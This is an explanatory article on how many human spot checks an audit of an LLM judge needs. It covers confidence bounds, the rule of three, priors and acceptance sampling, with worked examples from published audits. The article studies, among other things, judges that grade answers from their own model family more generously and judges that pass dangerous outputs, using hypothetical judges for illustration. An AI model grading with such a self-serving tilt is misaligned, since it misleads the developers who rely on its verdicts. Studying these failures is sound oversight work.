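# How many human spot checks it takes to find rare errors and small self-preference in an LLM judge

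## What a human spot check of an LLM judge measures

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the output of language models, sometimes its own. Developers use judges to score chatbot answers, compare models, and count how often a model complies with dangerous requests. The judge's decision, or verdict, can be a pass or fail, a score on a scale, or a choice of the better of two answers. Because judges make mistakes, people grade some of the same items and compare their grades with the judge's. This spot check, or audit, usually covers between a few dozen and a few hundred verdicts. In a sample of that size, it is hard to detect rare errors that do serious harm, such as passing a dangerous output, or a small bias towards answers from the judge's own model family, meaning models from the same developer.

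Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the LLM-as-a-judge method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and described three versions of it: the judge picks the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or grades with a reference solution. They wanted an alternative to human grading, which they considered the gold standard but found very slow and expensive. GPT-4 matched human preferences in more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as two people matched each other. They could not determine whether judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a higher win rate than human voters did, but the differences were small and the data limited.

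The use of LLM judges has since grown much faster than the practice of checking them against human grades. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. LLM judges appeared in under 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. Only about a third of the 2025 papers that used a judge, or 16% of all 2025 papers, compared it with human grades.

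People check only a sample of a judge's verdicts because checking them all would take too long. At three minutes a verdict, one person would need 5,000 hours to grade 100,000 verdicts again, which is close to three years of full-time work. Checking 300 takes 15 hours. The graders may also have to be specialists. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) names safety assessment and mental health as fields where expert ratings remain the standard for assessing a judge.

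### From the random draw to the comparison

The audit draws 300 of the 100,000 verdicts at random, giving each the same chance of selection. This random draw allows a conclusion about the 99,700 verdicts that no person has looked at. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports experiments in which simulated judges were deliberately spoiled, for instance by reversing their signal on about 8% of the items. The statistical guarantees still held because they depend on the random choice of items for human checking. The quality of the judges affected only how many human labels the method needed.

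An audit that doesn't sample at random can miss entire categories of data. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 chatbot conversations for hostility towards the model. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which flagged messages were genuine cases, and one author regraded the first rows of each file, 107 items in total. The file of word-list matches was sorted by category, so all 55 items regraded from it concerned profanity, and the human check included none of the other seven categories, such as threats and jailbreaks. In another file, 22.7% of the first 22 rows were genuine cases, compared with 8.1% of the whole file, a difference too large to attribute to chance according to the paper's own test.

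A team that wants to cover every category can stratify, drawing at random within each one. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, took 200 responses from each of five ways of framing a request. If the categories differ in size, the team has to weight each category's error rate by its share of all verdicts to get the overall rate.

Next, people grade the drawn items without seeing the judge's verdicts, because seeing a verdict makes them more likely to agree with it. Each grade is a human reference label, which can be wrong, so some teams collect several per item. The *SciIntBench* audit used the majority label from three annotators. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in LLM answers, averaged three ratings per item. Its judge agreed better with the average than the annotators agreed with each other, probably because averaging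 reduces the noise in individual ratings.

The last step is the comparison, item by item. The share of items on which judge and human disagree is the discordance rate, and the rest is the agreement. Many papers add Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. The correction matters most when one label is rare. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared two automated criteria for unsafe answers in a condition where hardly any answers were unsafe. The criteria agreed on 98.8% of responses, but kappa was only 0.387. The formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 98% agreement.

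### Agreement, grave misjudgments and tilt

Teams often want one audit to measure overall agreement, the rate of serious misjudgments, and the judge's bias towards its own model family. They can infer very little about the last two from overall agreement. Suppose that half of the 100,000 answers come from the judge's family and half from other developers, and that 200 of the 100,000 are dangerous and should fail. Three hypothetical judges each get 5,000 verdicts wrong.

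| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct human labels | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Dangerous answers passed, out of 200 | 2 | 150 | 2 |
| Own family: wrongly passed / wrongly failed | 1,250 / 1,250 | 1,250 / 1,250 | 2,500 / 0 |
| Other families: wrongly passed / wrongly failed | 1,250 / 1,250 | 1,250 / 1,250 | 0 / 2,500 |
| Tilt in the pass rate | none | none | 10 points |

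Judge B passes three in four dangerous answers, 150 in total. These make up 3% of its errors and 0.15% of all its verdicts, too few to noticeably change the agreement figure. Judge C raises the pass rate of models in its own family by 5 percentage points and lowers that of other models by 5, so a model from its family scores 10 points higher than an equally good model from another.

With an even split between the families, 10 points is also the largest tilt possible when the disagreement rate is 5%. That rate doesn't limit grave misjudgments in the same way, since a judge could pass all 200 dangerous answers and still reach 95% agreement.

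Researchers nevertheless treat high agreement as enough to trust a judge for any purpose. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes the usual practice, which is to validate the judge on a small human sample, report high agreement, and then run significance tests on the raw verdicts. In the paper's simulations, this produced too many false findings, and for many agreement measures on numeric scores the risk was highest where agreement was "almost perfect". The paper also includes a real judge with "substantial agreement" that would have led a researcher to publish a spurious result. Judge C illustrates one way this can happen, since its errors all shift the comparison in the same direction.

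A spot check meant to detect serious errors and self-preference has to record more than whether the human and the judge agree. For serious errors, the graders must mark how serious each error is. For self-preference, the records must show which model wrote each answer and whether the judge rated it too generously or too harshly.

### What 300 random checks can show

Judge A is wrong on 5% of its verdicts, so 300 random checks contain 15 disagreements on average. One sample may contain 11 and another 19, and this variation is called random sampling error. Its typical size is the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a share p in a sample of n. With p = 0.05 and n = 300, that is about 1.3 percentage points. The formula does not include the total number of verdicts, here 100,000. If the judge had given only 10,000, the standard error for 300 checks would hardly change, and the team would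 still need 1,200 checks to halve it.

A confidence level is how often a procedure gives a true answer over repeated samples. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is the highest error rate still compatible with the audit. With 15 disagreements in 300 checks, it is about 7.6%. If the graders find no error of a given kind in n checks, the bound is roughly 3/n, or 1% for 300 checks.

Suppose the team now tolerates 5% disagreement and rejects any judge that shows 22 or more disagreements in the 300 checks. A judge whose true disagreement rate is exactly 5% will fail about one audit in 20 by chance. This false alarm rate, 5% here, is the significance level. Power is the probability that the audit detects a fault of a given size if the fault is there. For a judge that disagrees on 8% of items, the power is about 70%, somewhat below the 80% that planners usually aim for.

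The same 300 checks have quite different power to detect the other faults. Judge B has passed 150 dangerous answers, and the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is only 36%. Judge C's fault is easier to detect if someone tallies the direction of the errors, because all 15 expected disagreements favour its family. But with a tilt of one point, a tenth of Judge C's, 2,750 of the 5,000 errors favour the family and 2,250 go against it. The expected split among 15 disagreements is then 8.25 to 6.75, which no one could distinguish from chance.

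### How large published audits are

Audits published in 2026 range from a few dozen items to about a thousand. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) is near the lower end, with 19 undergraduates rating answers to 40 mathematics questions. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) uses a random sample of 50.

| Audit | Items | Human graders | Choice of items |
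|---|---|---|---|
| *Justified or Just Convincing?* | 40 | 19 students, 16 ratings each | 10 from each of four scenarios |
| Liu and Böhme | 50 | two doctoral students | random |
| Zeng and colleagues | 107 | one author | first rows of each file |
| *Beyond Third-Person Audits* | 198 | five annotators, three per item | random within strata |
| Broadwater and Broadwater | 200 | one author | 100 from each of two models |
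| *SciIntBench* | 1,000 | three annotators | 200 from each of five framings |

In Liu and Böhme's study, an LLM judge decided whether each security finding reported by several LLM-based tools matched a known vulnerability. Two doctoral students in security graded 50 of the findings independently and blind. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48. In both errors, the judge had rejected a finding that the students considered a match. Liu and Böhme then checked every finding that the judge had accepted across the whole evaluation and found one false acceptance.

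That second check is stronger than any sample at removing wrongly accepted findings from the results, but it cannot reveal wrongly rejected ones. The authors had too many rejections to check them all. Of the 11 vulnerabilities that their own tool appeared to miss, two were in fact found by the tool and wrongly rejected by the judge. The audit also does not measure same-family preference, which the authors tried to keep out by choosing an OpenAI judge to grade an Anthropic model's findings.

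Broadwater and Broadwater rely far more on their 200 human labels. They ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark through two models, first five times and then 150 times each, and used GPT-4o-mini to label the roughly 1.77 million responses. One author graded 200 responses without seeing those labels and agreed with the judge on 80.0% of them. The author counted 96 responses as failures, of which the judge had caught 73, and gave the worst score to 15 of the 100 responses the judge had labelled safe. Broadwater and Broadwater add that most risk categories contain too few of the 200 responses for reliable per-category estimates.

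In the hostility study, agreement on the 107 items ranged from 83.3% in a group of 12 items to 100% in a group of 22. The paper's main result concerns the chatbot's apologies. The audit included 18 items on these, and the only disagreement was over an apology that the judge accepted and the human rejected. Zeng and colleagues call the audit "too small to resolve" whether the judge is too generous in general.

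The *SciIntBench* audit is the largest of these but covers under 5% of the 21,600 responses. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority on 90.8% of the valid cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. Both judges did worst on covertly framed requests.

Even when a paper calculates its sample size in advance, the calculation may not be designed to detect rare errors or small self-preference. *Evaluation of large language model performance in assessing health economic study quality* set a minimum of 97 papers for a representative sample, assuming a proportion of one half, a margin of error of 10 points and 95% confidence (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.10² = 96.04, rounded up). A second calculation covered the kappa between the reviewers and the LLM. A margin of 10 points is reasonable for a proportion near one half, but it is far too wide for judge B's grave misjudgments, which make up 0.15% of its verdicts.

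## What zero or a few observed errors prove

Suppose people check 300 random verdicts and find no grave misjudgment. The observed rate is zero, and the familiar margin-of-error formula, which gave the health economics study its minimum of 97 papers, no longer works. For an observed share p̂ in n checks, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

With p̂ = 0, the square root is also zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% whether there were 300 clean checks or three. That interval implies that the judge never makes a grave mistake, which neither sample can prove.

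The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows error bars collapsing in this way on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. Medicine has had the same problem for longer. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (Jovanovic and Zalenski, 1997) observed that studies with no serious side effects commonly reported no confidence interval.

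### The rule of three

Let p be the judge's true rate of grave misjudgments. If the graders recognise every grave misjudgment they see, n independent checks of random verdicts will all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. For 300 checks, this probability is 74% if p is 0.1%, 22% if p is 0.5% and 4.9% if p is 1%. Finding no grave misjudgments in 300 checks is therefore weak evidence against a rate of 0.1% and fairly strong evidence against a rate of 1%.

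The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean audit has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, the result is 0.994%. The number three comes from taking logarithms of the first line, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n. The constant changes to 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%, so 300 clean checks give a bound of 1.5% at 99% confidence.

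| Checks, no errors found | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n | Errors still compatible among 100,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% | about 5,800 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | about 2,950 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.0% | about 990 |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.60% | about 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | about 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | about 100 |

If an audit of 300 verdicts finds no grave misjudgments, up to about 990 may still remain among the 100,000 verdicts, a rate of 0.99%. Such an audit of Judge B would probably find none. The 0.99% bound would then be correct but useless, since even a judge that passed all 200 dangerous answers would have a rate of only 0.2%.

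The rule became known through medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) also credits a 1981 article by Louis. One of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples was a new contrast agent for X-ray images. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in its first 167. By the rule, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's. The old agent would have had a 78% chance of causing no serious reaction in 167 patients.

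Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) introduced the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder, none of which reported a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation as the "method of choice" based on a single such series. They advised using 3/n for samples above 30, though the error is small even at 20, where the rule gives 15% and the exact formula 14%.

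### When the audit finds one, two or three errors

The same reasoning works when the graders do find errors. Instead of the chance of no errors, the calculation uses the chance of finding at most as many as the audit found. For one error, the bound is the p that solves

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no errors, and the second is the chance of exactly one. Clopper and Pearson introduced this method in 1934, and it is still used for language models. *COIN* (2025), which keeps a model's error rate under a set limit by having it answer only some questions, applies the upper bound. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the lower bound to pass/fail tests and writes it as a percentile of the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. In that form, the upper bound for k errors in n checks is the 95th percentile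 of Beta(k + 1, n − k), which a spreadsheet can compute.

| Errors found | Approximate bound | Exact bound for 300 checks | Errors still compatible among 100,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 0.99% | about 990 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 1.57% | about 1,570 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 2.08% | about 2,080 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 2.56% | about 2,560 |

A single error raises the upper bound by more than half. The normal formula is also badly wrong here. For 1 error in 300, it gives a one-sided upper bound of 0.88%, which is lower than the exact bound for no errors in 300.

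Liu and Böhme's random sample of 50 contained two disagreements, so the true disagreement rate could be as high as 12%. Both were wrong rejections. The sample contained no wrong acceptances, but these could still make up as much as 5.8% of all findings. In the hostility study's group of 22 items with full agreement, the true disagreement rate could be nearly 13% even if the items had been drawn at random.

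Published bounds also differ because some are one-sided and others two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end for a clean audit solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, which gives about 3.69/n, or 1.22% for 300 checks. But a rate can't fall below zero, so this interval can be wrong only at its upper end. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a page in a statistics software manual, explains that the confidence is therefore 97.5%. A team that takes its bound from software should check whether it is one-sided or two-sided before comparing it with 3/n.

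The exact Clopper–Pearson bound is the safer choice for an upper limit on grave misjudgments, although Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide in practice. They prefer either a Bayesian interval or the approximate one that Wilson proposed in 1927. In their simulated benchmarks with 100 questions and known accuracy, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals did so close to 95% of the time. But the simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so only about one in a hundred had an error rate below 1%. In that range, Wilson's formula can give a one-sided upper bound that is too low. For 0 errors in 300 checks, its 95% bound is 0.89%, yet a judge with a true error rate of 0.9% has a 6.6% chance of making no errors in 300 checks, more than the 5% that a 95% bound allows.

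### Checking until the result is good enough

All these bounds assume that the team fixed the number of checks beforehand. Suppose instead that a team wants to report an error rate below 1% and keeps checking until it can. It stops at 300 checks if it has found no errors, at 473 if it has found only one, and at 628 if it has found only two. A judge with a true error rate of exactly 1% will pass at one of these three stops about 9% of the time, more than the 5% that the team's claim of 95% confidence allows. Each further stop raises that chance.

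Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, address this problem for developers who test a system until they feel ready to release it. Their bound remains valid whenever the developer stops. It applies to the chance that the next output fails in a way that testing has not yet revealed, which is different from the error rate.

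A similar problem arises when graders watch for several kinds of grave misjudgment and only some turn up in the audit. Applying 3/n to each missing kind gives bounds that are too low to hold for all of them at once, because with ten kinds on the list, there are ten chances for a fairly common one to escape the sample by luck. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simple correction that raises the bound to ln(M/0.05)/n, where M is the number of kinds. For ten kinds and 300 checks, it is about 1.8%. M has to include the kinds that did turn up, because counting only the missing ones would mean choosing the categories after seeing the results, and the stated confidence would no longer hold. The paper then uses the observed counts to derive tighter bounds. If none of the ten kinds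 appears, the team can treat them as a single category, and the ordinary bound of 0.99% covers their combined rate.

### Neither an estimate nor a probability of safety

The figure of 990 is an upper bound, at 95% confidence, on the number of grave misjudgments in the 100,000 verdicts after a clean audit. It is not a forecast, and the true number may be zero. A larger bound does not mean a worse judge, because a small sample produces a large bound even when the risk is tiny, as Eypasch and colleagues point out for surgery.

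Quigley, Revie and Dawson argue in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that decision makers also need a best estimate, and that zero is a poor one. They propose 2/(5n), which gives 0.13% for 300 clean checks. In one of their examples, 1 in 100 sepsis cases nationwide ended in an avoidable death, and a hospital that had changed its procedures then saw no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%, while their formula gives an estimate of 0.8%, which they read as a sign of lower risk. But at the national rate of 1%, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. The clean record is therefore little evidence that the new procedures helped, and the estimate fell below 1% mainly because of the formula.

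Quigley and colleagues are more convincing when they warn against combining several upper bounds in one calculation, because the pessimism accumulates. A pessimistic input can also produce an optimistic result. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, analyse a blood test for a disorder that affects 1 newborn in 250,000. After about 13,000 correct negative results, the test came back positive for Smith's own daughter. If the test never gave false positives, she would certainly have had the disorder. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 13,000, the probability is only 4.9%. Winkler and colleagues later showed that the rule of three, with its higher rate of 3 in 13,000, lowers it to 1.8%. The bound looks cautious, but it makes the disorder seem less likely. Similarly, using an upper bound on a judge's false-alarm rate would make a flagged answer seem less likely to be dangerous.

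The 95% describes how often the method gives a true bound, not the probability that this particular judge's rate is below 0.99%. Suppose 100 judges each have a true error rate of exactly 1%. About five of them will show no errors in an audit of 300, and each of those five will receive a bound of 0.99%, which is false. The method is wrong for only about 5 of the 100 judges, as 95% confidence allows, but none of those five is 95% likely to be under the bound.

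The bound can also be interpreted without referring to confidence. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), two letters responding to Winkler and colleagues, Eddings suggested comparing how well different error rates explain the data. A clean audit is certain if the error rate is zero and has a 1 in 20 chance if the rate is 0.99%. The exact 95% bound is the error rate at which the first probability is 20 times the second.

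*Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events* (Iwasaki and Yoshida, 2005) applies the rule to future cases. If an event does not occur among n patients, it could quite possibly occur three times among another n. A team that finds no grave misjudgments in an audit of 300 should therefore not be surprised to find three in the next 300.

### What a prior adds

To state a probability that the judge's error rate is below some limit, a team needs a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each error rate was before the audit. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the audit results to give a posterior distribution. Beta distributions are convenient priors because updating them takes only addition. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is roughly equivalent to having seen *a* errors in *a* + *b* earlier checks, and after 300 checks with no errors it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + 300).

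A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. In *A Look at the Rule of Three* (1997), Jovanovic and Levy showed that after n checks with no errors, the 95th percentile of the posterior is about 3/(n + 1). For 300 clean checks, the percentile is 0.99%. It matches the exact bound to two decimals but has a different meaning, because someone who accepts the uniform prior can say that the judge's error rate is below 0.99% with 95% probability.

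The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard way to express ignorance. It places more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. After the same 300 checks, its 95th percentile is only 0.64%, which is about 350 fewer errors per 100,000 verdicts than under the uniform prior. Winkler and colleagues show that other symmetric beta priors can bring this percentile as close to zero as one likes. They also object that such priors are unrealistic for rare events. Both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior imply an implausible 50% chance that the judge commits a grave misjudgment in more than half of its verdicts.

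Winkler and colleagues therefore argue for informative priors, which draw on what people already know. In the contrast agent example, they assume an average risk of 0.15% for the new agent, the same as the old agent's, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. The distribution Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both assumptions. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95th percentile for the risk is 0.11%, a sixteenth of the 1.8% from the rule of three.

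Most of that gain comes from the prior. Its shape implies a probability of about two thirds that the risk is below one in a million before anyone has tested the agent on a patient, even though the prior seems to count for only 28 patients. This confidence comes from the curve that Winkler and colleagues chose to fit the two stated assumptions, which don't themselves require it.

For priors of the form Beta(1, b), Jovanovic and Levy's bound is about 3/(n + b), so the prior has the same effect as b additional clean checks. For the newborn test, Winkler and colleagues used Beta(1, 999), based on information about the test and on expert advice. If a team used the same prior for an LLM judge, its bound after 300 clean checks would be 0.23%. The prior alone gives 0.30%, so the audit would contribute very little, and a reader who doubts the prior would have no reason to accept the 0.23%.

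The reply to the letters recommends that researchers commit to a prior, report the posterior and show how the conclusions change under other reasonable priors. If the prior for an LLM judge summarises earlier audits of the same judge on similar material, the additional checks are real and it makes sense to count them. If it rests on a general impression that the judge is good, the lower bound only restates that impression as a number, and the team should report the 0.99% from the audit beside it.

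### When the batch is small

The rule of three assumes that the checks are independent draws from an endless supply of verdicts. This is accurate enough for 300 checks out of 100,000 verdicts, but when people check a substantial share of a small batch, fewer unchecked verdicts remain that could contain errors. Suppose the judge has given only 1,000 verdicts, and people check 300 of them without finding a grave misjudgment.

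If the batch contains exactly one bad verdict, the chance that it is among the 700 unchecked ones is 700/1,000. With two bad verdicts, the chance that the audit misses both is (700/1,000) × (699/999), because after placing the first there are 699 unchecked places left among 999. For D bad verdicts, the product has D factors:

(700/1,000) × (699/999) × (698/998) × …

With eight factors, the product is 5.7%, and with nine it is 4.0%. After the clean audit, we can therefore be 95% confident that the batch contains at most eight bad verdicts. The ordinary bound of 0.99% would have allowed nine. Subtracting half the sample from the batch before applying the ordinary bound gives a quick approximation. Here, 0.99% of 850 is 8.4, which rounds down to 8.

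| Verdicts in the batch | Most bad verdicts compatible with 300 clean checks | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4 | 0.67% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.80% |
| 3,000 | 28 | 0.93% |
| 10,000 | 97 | 0.97% |
| 100,000 | 992 | 0.99% |

The correction is small unless people check a large part of the batch. Even if they check half of a batch of 600, four bad verdicts could remain. They would have to check 950 of 1,000 verdicts to rule out a single bad one with 95% confidence.

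The smaller bound also applies only to the verdicts in the batch. If the team wants to use the judge on new answers of the same kind, the 1,000 verdicts are themselves a sample of its possible verdicts, so the bound on its error rate is still 0.99%. Even if people checked all 1,000 and found no errors, the judge's error rate on future answers could be as high as 0.30%.

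## How large an audit must be to catch a rare misjudgment

A team that is still planning its audit needs to know how likely the sample is to contain a grave misjudgment at all. At a true rate of p, the chance that n checks include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 checks and a rate of 0.1%, this is 26%. The other 74% of such audits find nothing, although 100 of the 100,000 verdicts are grave misjudgments. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the team needs

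n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

checks, rounded up. This is the equation behind the rule of three, solved for the number of checks instead of the rate.

| True rate | Chance of seeing an error in 300 checks | In 1,000 | In 3,000 | In 10,000 | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 29,956 |

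An error rate ten times lower takes ten times as many checks. Judge B passed 150 dangerous answers in 100,000 verdicts, so its audit would need about 2,000 checks. The last figure in the table is nearly a third of the batch, so the small-batch correction lowers it a little, to about 25,900 checks to catch at least one of ten bad verdicts among 100,000.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used this calculation to plan an audit in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They read transcripts of AI agents to look for flaws in the tests, such as answers left where the agent could find them. To rule out a flaw rate of 5%, they needed 59 clean transcripts if the readers noticed every flaw, and 119 if the readers noticed only half. For a rate of 2.5%, they give 99 and 199, which look too low, since the same formula gives 119 and 239. They call it "functionally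 impossible" to rule out very low rates without an extremely large sample.

An audit needs still more checks when it has to support several claims at once. *RUBRICWORLD* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the scoring instructions of an LLM grader and tests each change on fresh answers. A change may spoil at most 8% of the decisions that were correct before. Showing this with 95% confidence takes at least 36 such decisions, with none spoiled. In the paper's worked example, four bounds have to hold at once, so each gets a quarter of the 5% error allowance, and the minimum rises to 53. If the claim covers five rounds of changes, the minimum rises to 72 per round. When a sample is too small to meet the limit even with a perfect result, the system marks the change "unsupported" instead of rejecting it. A plan to certify an error rate under 0.1% with 300 checks would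 be unsupported in the same sense, because 300 checks are too few even if they find no errors.

### What the checks cost

At three minutes per verdict, 2,995 checks take 150 hours and 29,956 take about 1,500 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. The time per item varies widely with the material. Two annotators in *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026) each checked 500 Luxembourgish sentences in six hours, or 43 seconds per sentence. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) estimates that a trained rater needs six to eight minutes to score a five-minute conversation with a voice assistant. Scoring 100 conversations with three raters each takes about 35 hours of work, or 21 minutes per conversation.

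| Checks | 43 seconds, one grader | 3 minutes, one grader | 7 minutes, three graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 4 hours | 15 hours | 105 hours |
| 2,995 | 36 hours | 150 hours | 1,050 hours |
| 29,956 | 360 hours | 1,500 hours | 10,500 hours |

Checks cost much more when they require specialists. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that an expert oncologist's labels can cost up to $500 an hour and that some tasks take several hours. At $500 an hour, 2,995 checks would cost about $75,000 if each took three minutes and about $1.5 million if each took an hour.

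Larger samples are common where people do not have to grade each item. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs of a model typically contain no failure, and that measuring a model's failure rates before and after further training takes a few hundred thousand runs. In software testing, certifying a failure rate of one in a billion through sampling alone takes about three billion clean runs, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). A team auditing an LLM judge can't hand the grading to a machine in the same way, because the team is checking a machine's grades. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by sampling more often where models tend to fail.

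### Giving a good judge a fair chance to pass

Suppose a team wants to show that the rate of grave misjudgments is under 0.1%. It plans 2,995 checks and will accept the judge only if none of them finds a grave misjudgment. A judge with a true rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of passing. The documentation for reliability, a software library for engineers, also gives a figure of 2,995 and warns that a single failure means the test has not shown what it was meant to show.

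Factories have long had a remedy, which is to allow a few errors and check more items. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, writes such a plan as (n, c): inspect n items and accept the batch if at most c are defective. The probability of acceptance is

P(accept) = Σ C(n, d) × p^d × (1 − p)^(n−d), summed over d = 0, 1, …, c

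C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d items out of n. With the handbook's example plan, (52, 3), a batch with 3% defective items passes 93% of the time, and one with 10% passes 22% of the time. To choose a plan, the team names a good rate that should usually pass and a bad rate that should rarely pass. The chance of rejecting a batch at the good rate is the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting one at the bad rate is the consumer's risk. These two requirements determine n and c, which a computer has to find by trial. A reliability standard from ASTM, an international standards body, also sets a sample size and a maximum number of failures in advance.

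For the LLM judge, let the bad rate be 0.1% and the consumer's risk 5%. Each of the following plans meets that requirement.

| Plan: checks, errors allowed | Hours at 3 minutes each | Passes a judge at 0.01% | At 0.02% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995, none | 150 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 4,742, one | 237 | 92% | 75% | 31% |
| 6,294, two | 315 | 97% | 87% | 39% |
| 7,752, three | 388 | 99% | 93% | 46% |

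A judge with an error rate of exactly 0.1% passes any of the four plans about 5% of the time, so allowing three errors doesn't make the test more lenient towards bad judges. The extra checks reduce a good judge's risk of failing, from 45% to 7% at an error rate of 0.02%.

They can also save work. NIST's handbook gives a formula for the average amount of inspection when people go through every item of a rejected batch:

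average checks = n + (1 − P(accept)) × (N − n)

where N is the size of the batch. If the team regrades all 100,000 verdicts whenever the judge fails, the plan with no errors allowed leads to 46,700 checks on average for the judge at 0.02%. The plan with three errors allowed leads to 14,400. The smallest audit is therefore the most expensive one in this case. If the team can replace a failed judge cheaply, the comparison may come out the other way.

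The team has to choose c before the audit starts, because the stated confidence no longer holds if the team extends the audit after finding an error. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control programs trained by trial and error, recommends starting small and adding trials only while certification still looks possible. This saves effort on programs that are unlikely to be certified, but the bound then has to account for checking the data repeatedly.

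*CORE-RL* also points out that the required number of trials grows rapidly as the true rate approaches the limit. As the last column of the table shows, a judge with half the tolerated error rate still fails more often than it passes, even with 7,752 checks. To give it about an 80% chance of passing, the team would need about 19,400 checks with 12 errors allowed, which would take 970 hours. Improving a judge that close to the limit would probably take less work than proving that it is good enough.

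### How far a clean result should move belief

Many teams will run a smaller audit anyway. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result then provides. The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, about tests in which people try to get harmful outputs from a model. Its algebra also applies to a judge's errors, because harmful outputs and judge errors are both yes-or-no events that occur at some rate in independent trials.

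Kaur compares two hypotheses: an elevated rate p_u and an acceptable rate p_s, usually half as high. The likelihood ratio shows how much more or less probable the result is under the first than under the second. For n clean trials, it is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. For 520 clean trials, the ratio for a rate of 0.1% against a rate of 0.05% is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%. For a clean audit of 300 verdicts, the ratio is 0.86 and the probability falls only to 46%.

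A single failure in n trials multiplies the odds by

Λ₁ = (p_u/p_s) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n−1)

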